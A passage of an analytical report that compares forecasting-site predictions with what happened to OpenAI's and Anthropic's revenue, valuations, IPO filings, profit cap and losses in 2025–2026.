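Even if OpenAI repeated its third-quarter growth in the fourth quarter, its revenue for the year would fall far short of the Metaculus estimate. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports finance chief Friar's remarks that business sales had doubled from the previous quarter, that consumer sales had grown 20%, and that each now brought in half of revenue. If both grew at those rates again, fourth-quarter revenue would be $16 billion and the year's total $38.4 billion. OpenAI itself projects about $35 billion for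 the year. If that is right, the Metaculus estimate is 45% too high.

OpenAI's run rate would have needed to grow about 4.8-fold during 2026, to roughly $100 billion, for the company to book $50.7 billion that year. The three companies' combined revenue grew at that pace in 2025. Perhaps forecasters raised their expectations after that surprise, but for OpenAI rather than for Anthropic, which had been growing faster.

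But the short title doesn't specify the kind of revenue, and some forecasters may have been thinking of the run rate at the end of the year. In that case $50.7 billion was a cautious estimate, only 2.4 times the run rate at the start of 2026 and close to OpenAI's reported budget. OpenAI's run rate had almost reached that figure by the end of September, so the forecast would probably turn out too low. Until the question resolves, it is only a possible counterexample.

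### $100 billion in 2027

IY's question 38405 is whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Forecasters have always stayed near 50%, apart from the two who answered when the question opened.

On 4 September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus question 39671 gave a 47.3% chance that the forecast would be above 45% a week later. The forecast stood at 51% in mid-September, so the answer was probably yes. It was 54% at the end of October and about 50% in mid-November. The latest available value, from the first half of 2026, is 55%.

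In 2025 that was a bold forecast. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic projected a combined $85 billion in revenue for 2027, and described even that as optimistic. Metaculus forecasters gave about even odds that a single company would beat the total. OpenAI's chief executive soon became more optimistic too, hinting that the company could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). The Metaculus forecast was no higher two weeks later.

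The 55% forecast looks too low as of late 2026. If Anthropic started 2027 with a run rate of $81 billion, it would need steady growth of 50% over the year to book $100 billion. Its run rate grew 25% in the three months to the end of October. If it keeps up that pace until New Year, it will start 2027 at about $94 billion and need growth of only about 14% over the year.

OpenAI has further to go, since it would need to grow 3.5-fold from $50 billion, or about 2-fold if it first reaches its year-end target of $70 billion. FutureSearch expects a run rate of roughly $95 billion in mid-2027, which would put revenue for the year just under the threshold. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable chance of reaching $100 billion even if Anthropic does not.

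The question could still resolve No if Anthropic's growth suddenly collapsed or its accounting changed. If booking revenue net cut Anthropic's current run rate by 20% to 40%, the run rate would fall to between $49 billion and $65 billion and would need to grow about 2.3-fold to 3.6-fold in 2027 for a Yes. FutureSearch considers a forced accounting change unlikely now that the S-1 has set out Anthropic's policy, which the company kept unchanged through five amended drafts.

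## Forecasts of valuations, IPOs and profits against what happened

### The first $1 trillion valuation

Metaculus' *Which year will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic first reach a valuation* (2025), question 38601, asks when one of these companies will first be worth $1 trillion. The answer is 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic both passed that mark that November. In mid-September 2025, forecasters still thought 2027 was the most likely of the six options.

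| Year | Mid-September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Mid-November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20.1% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| 2027 | 32.6% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| 2028 | 19.8% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Three other options | 27.5% | 11.2% | 12.3% |

The September figures come from a list of related questions beside *When will the first company with a market cap above the given ...* (will_aldred, 2024), and the October figures come from a similar list beside *Will Alphabet’s (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2023).

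The forecast for 2026 more than doubled in about seven weeks, while the forecast for 2027 hardly moved. In that time, OpenAI employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, and the company completed a restructuring that cleared the way for an IPO. IY's question page shows a Business Insider headline from 30 October, "OpenAI could go public next year at a $1 trillion valuation", beside a forecast of 47.2% for 2026. The forecast on IY's own question, about $100 billion of revenue in 2027, rose by only three percentage points over the same period. Forecasters seem to have revised their expectations of the companies' valuations much more than their expectations of revenue.

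The table below shows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations grew. The figures up to 2025 come from company announcements and press reports, and some of OpenAI's are based on sales of existing shares rather than funding rounds.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | about $29B | about $4B |
| Early 2024 | about $86B | about $18B |
| October 2024 | $157B | – |
| March 2025 | $300B | $61.5B |
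| September and October 2025 | $500B | $183B |
| February and March 2026 | $852B | $380B |
| May 2026 | – | $965B |
| November 2026 | $1.25T | $1.3T to $1.75T |

Simple extrapolation would have justified more confidence in a $1 trillion valuation in 2026 than the forecasters had. OpenAI's valuation grew 3.2-fold in the year to October 2025, and at that pace it would have doubled again to $1 trillion by May 2026. Anthropic's tripled in the six months to September 2025, a pace that would have taken it to $1 trillion in mid-June 2026. OpenAI took six months longer than its trend implied. Anthropic was almost exactly on schedule, and its May 2026 round left it 3.5% short of $1 trillion.

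OpenAI reached a $1 trillion valuation first. On 6 November 2026, investors wired it $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The October 2025 headlines were right about the company and the year, but OpenAI passed $1 trillion through a private funding round rather than an IPO.

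Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq 13 days later. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) ranks this ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

News outlets reported different valuations at that closing price. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion, which implies about 13.4 billion shares, while ABC News gives $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion. The larger count probably includes employees' stock options and other shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. Market capitalization normally covers only shares outstanding, so $1.3 trillion looks like the better figure. Even at the $83 offer price, Anthropic would be worth $1.1 trillion using the smaller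 count.

The answer to question 38601 is therefore 2026, even if its resolution criteria exclude private rounds. Metaculus scheduled the resolution for April 2030 and may not have formally recorded this answer yet.

On the baseline formula for six options, the September forecast of 20.1% would score +10 and the October forecast of 46.8% would score +58 if each stood for the question's whole planned duration, which runs to January 2030. Someone who first forecast on 30 October 2025 and kept 2026 at 46.8% until OpenAI's round would earn points for 372 of 1,665 days and finish with about +13.

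### Which company will be worth more

Another Metaculus question is whether OpenAI or Anthropic will have the higher valuation on 1 January 2027. Only four people had answered it when the page was copied in the first half of 2026, and the site was still hiding their combined forecast.

The result may depend on how Metaculus counts Anthropic's shares. With 13.4 billion shares, Anthropic's valuation would fall below OpenAI's $1.25 trillion if the share price dropped below about $93, which is 4% under the first day's close. With 18 billion, the price would have to drop below about $69, which is 29% under the close. The larger count, which gave Anthropic a comfortable lead on its first day of trading, allows a fairer comparison because a private company's post-money valuation usually includes options and other shares not yet issued.

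Investors had already begun to value Anthropic above OpenAI in the spring. In June, PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private markets, rated Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for quality and OpenAI 4.8. Dividing each company's valuation by its score gives $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI, and PitchBook concluded that one of the two was mispriced. Since then OpenAI's valuation has risen 47% and Anthropic's has risen 81% on the larger share count. That fits the view that Anthropic was cheaper for its quality, although one firm's quality score is a weak basis for valuing a company.

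### The first $5 trillion company

Forecasters also predicted too late a date for the first listed company worth $5 trillion or more. In January 2025, Metaculus question 11161, *When will a publicly traded company have a market cap*, had a median forecast of June 2028 from 23 forecasters, with an interquartile range from November 2025 to November 2031. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reached $5 trillion on 29 October 2025, more than two and a half years before the median and just before the lower quartile.

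The median was a reasonable guess for a stock market in normal times. Apple, then the most valuable company, was worth roughly $3.7 trillion and would have reached $5 trillion in mid-2028 if it had grown about 9% a year. Forecasters gave about a 25% chance to a date as early as the actual one, so their error was milder than the one AI Digest respondents made on revenue.

Nvidia's value had fallen to $3.6 trillion by 19 November 2026, while Apple's had risen to $5.1 trillion, according to ABC News. A similar fall in OpenAI's or Anthropic's value would not change the answer to question 38601, which depends only on the first time a company reaches the threshold.

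### The 2024 IPO questions

The two oldest Metaculus IPO questions were whether OpenAI and Anthropic would announce IPO plans in the news sections of their websites before October 1, 2024. Forecasters had one day in August to answer the OpenAI question. Their median forecast was 30%, with the middle half of answers between 22.5% and 45%. The median on the Anthropic question was 25%. Both questions resolved No.

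Those forecasts would score +49 and +58, which is low for such easy questions; a forecast of 2% would have scored +97. The questions could resolve Yes only if a company with no known plan to list decided on an IPO and announced it on one particular web page within two months.

Both questions belonged to a tournament for AI forecasters, so the high numbers probably reflect how bots behaved in 2024. The bots may have given probabilities too close to 50% on unfamiliar questions. There is no separate human forecast for comparison.

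### Did OpenAI file for an IPO in 2026?

At the start of 2026, OpenAI looked likely to list first. Nolan reported in January that it was racing to beat Anthropic to market and planned an IPO for the fourth quarter. But Anthropic filed a draft S-1 first, submitting it confidentially on 1 June, as Garfinkle (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*.

OpenAI made its own confidential submission a week later, on 8 June. It announced the submission because it expected the news to leak, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

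Anthropic then went public, while OpenAI delayed its IPO. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, so it could begin marketing its shares on 10 November at the earliest, according to FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic's first day of public trading occur before OpenAI's first day*. It was trading by 19 November. By July, PitchBook was analyzing a delay of OpenAI's IPO from September 2026 to 2027. In September, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and called an IPO "ill-advised" for the time being, citing safety priorities and the company's structure, as FutureSearch reports. Later that month, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks about the private funding that closed in November.

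Metaculus had three relevant forecasts in the first half of 2026. Their accuracy depends on whether a confidential submission counts as filing. The table gives the result and the baseline score under each rule, assuming that each forecast stayed the same for the whole life of its question and that OpenAI makes no public filing before the end of the year.

| Question | Forecast | Confidential submission counts | Only a public filing counts |
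|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI file for an IPO in 2026? | 80% | Yes, +68 | No, −132 |
| Will OpenAI file an S-1 before 2027? | 87% | Yes, +80 | No, −194 |
| Will Anthropic file an S-1 before July 1, 2026? | 28% | Yes, −84 | No, +53 |

If confidential submissions count, the forecasters were right about OpenAI but underestimated how quickly Anthropic would submit. If only public filings count, they were right that Anthropic would not file by July but badly overconfident about OpenAI.

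The SEC says a company "submits" a draft for confidential review and "files" the public version, so a strict reader would count only the public one. But journalists ignore this distinction, and both Fortune headlines from June use the word "files". Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet with cryptocurrency, specified in advance what would count for a similar question. Its rule, reproduced by ClearMarket, accepts either a public filing or a confidential submission that meets certain conditions.

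OpenAI could still make the issue irrelevant. Large companies typically price their shares about four weeks after filing publicly, according to FutureSearch, so a company planning to list in late January 2027 might file publicly in December. Nothing suggests that OpenAI plans to move that quickly, particularly after raising $11 billion in November.

In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would file an S-1 before 2027, based on six forecasters. It later rose to 87%, based on 40 forecasters.

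### Filing and trading are different events

Other sites asked when OpenAI's shares would start trading, which avoids the argument about filing. Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of OpenAI trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025) counts any route to the stock market.

In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI go public in 2026?* gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would complete an IPO and begin trading that year. This is compatible with the 80% chance of a filing in 2026 on Metaculus. If both forecasts were right, a filing that year would have had a 30% chance of leading to a listing by the end of the year.

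Traders with real money at stake were more optimistic than Manifold's users, and did worse. Dune, a data analysis site, compared prices on Polymarket with those on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for bets on events. In early June, the price for an OpenAI IPO by 31 December implied a 71% chance on Polymarket and 86% on Kalshi. Later that month, they had dropped to 53% and 64%. Under Metaculus's scoring formula, Manifold's 24% would score +60 and Polymarket's 71% would score −79.

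Some of the gap between Polymarket and Kalshi may come from their rules. Polymarket's contracts required shares to start trading, but a Kalshi contract from April, listed in Improve the News' *Will OpenAI Complete an IPO by the End of 2026?*, required only that OpenAI officially announce an IPO before February 2027.

The same list includes a forecast that has held up well. On 31 March FutureSearch predicted that OpenAI would go public in May 2027, after Anthropic, and end its first day worth about $1 trillion. The timing fits OpenAI's current plan to go public sometime in 2027, but the valuation now looks low because private investors have already invested at a higher one.

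### OpenAI's profit cap

Metaculus has asked far less about profit. Its only question on the subject appears to be *Will OpenAI reach its profit cap for the first round of investors by 2035?* (number 4873). It seems to have none on when either company will first make an annual profit.

The 100-fold cap dates from 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could collect up to $1 billion, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit. Investors would probably reach the cap only if the company made large profits for years or let them sell their stakes at a very high price.

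In September 2025, 73 forecasters put the chance of reaching OpenAI's cap on investor returns by 2035 at 51%. OpenAI abolished the cap the following month, when it restructured its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Investors received ordinary shares with no limit on their returns.

OpenAI had announced in May 2025 that it intended to drop the cap, so the 51% was doubtful even at the time. Many of the 73 forecasts may have been years old, because the question opened in 2020.

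Annulment now seems the most natural outcome, because the question assumes a cap that no longer exists. Administrators could also resolve it No, because nobody reached the cap while it was in force, or base the resolution on whether the first investors eventually make 100 times their money anyway. At a company valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake bought when OpenAI was worth $12.5 billion would have grown 100-fold on paper if later funding rounds had not diluted it. Because those rounds did dilute early stakes, a 100-fold gain would require having invested at a considerably lower valuation.

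### Losses and the first profitable quarter

Both companies have reported large losses. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, puts Anthropic's 2025 loss at $42 billion, most of which was probably an accounting charge. When investors hold securities that can convert into shares, a company may have to record an increase in the value of those securities as a loss, and Anthropic's valuation rose several-fold during 2025. Tangermann attributes the loss to expenses that far exceed revenue, but $42 billion is about nine times Anthropic's revenue that year, too much for running costs to be a plausible explanation.

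OpenAI's accounts show the same effect. It reportedly lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion, and more than half of the loss came from revaluing investors' convertible interests. Its underlying losses were still large. In 2024, it expected to lose about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion.

Operating profit, which excludes such revaluations, is a better guide to whether a business covers its costs. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, earning $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion, a margin of about 8%. That result is hard to reconcile with Tangermann's description of the company as "nowhere near profitable". However, Anthropic's costs jumped in the third quarter, and a profit in one quarter doesn't establish a profit for the full year.

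Anthropic's own forecast had been more cautious. According to projections that The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, the company expected to break even in 2028. OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion that year and its first profit in 2030.

OpenAI's target depends on revenue growing enough to cover the spending it has already committed to. Deutscher cites a July 2026 report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments, about 19 times the revenue it expects for 2026. The payments are spread over many years, but they leave OpenAI more exposed than most companies to a slowdown in growth. Its president, Greg Brockman, disclosed in November that growth had slowed in the first half of 2026, before new models and coding tools revived it.
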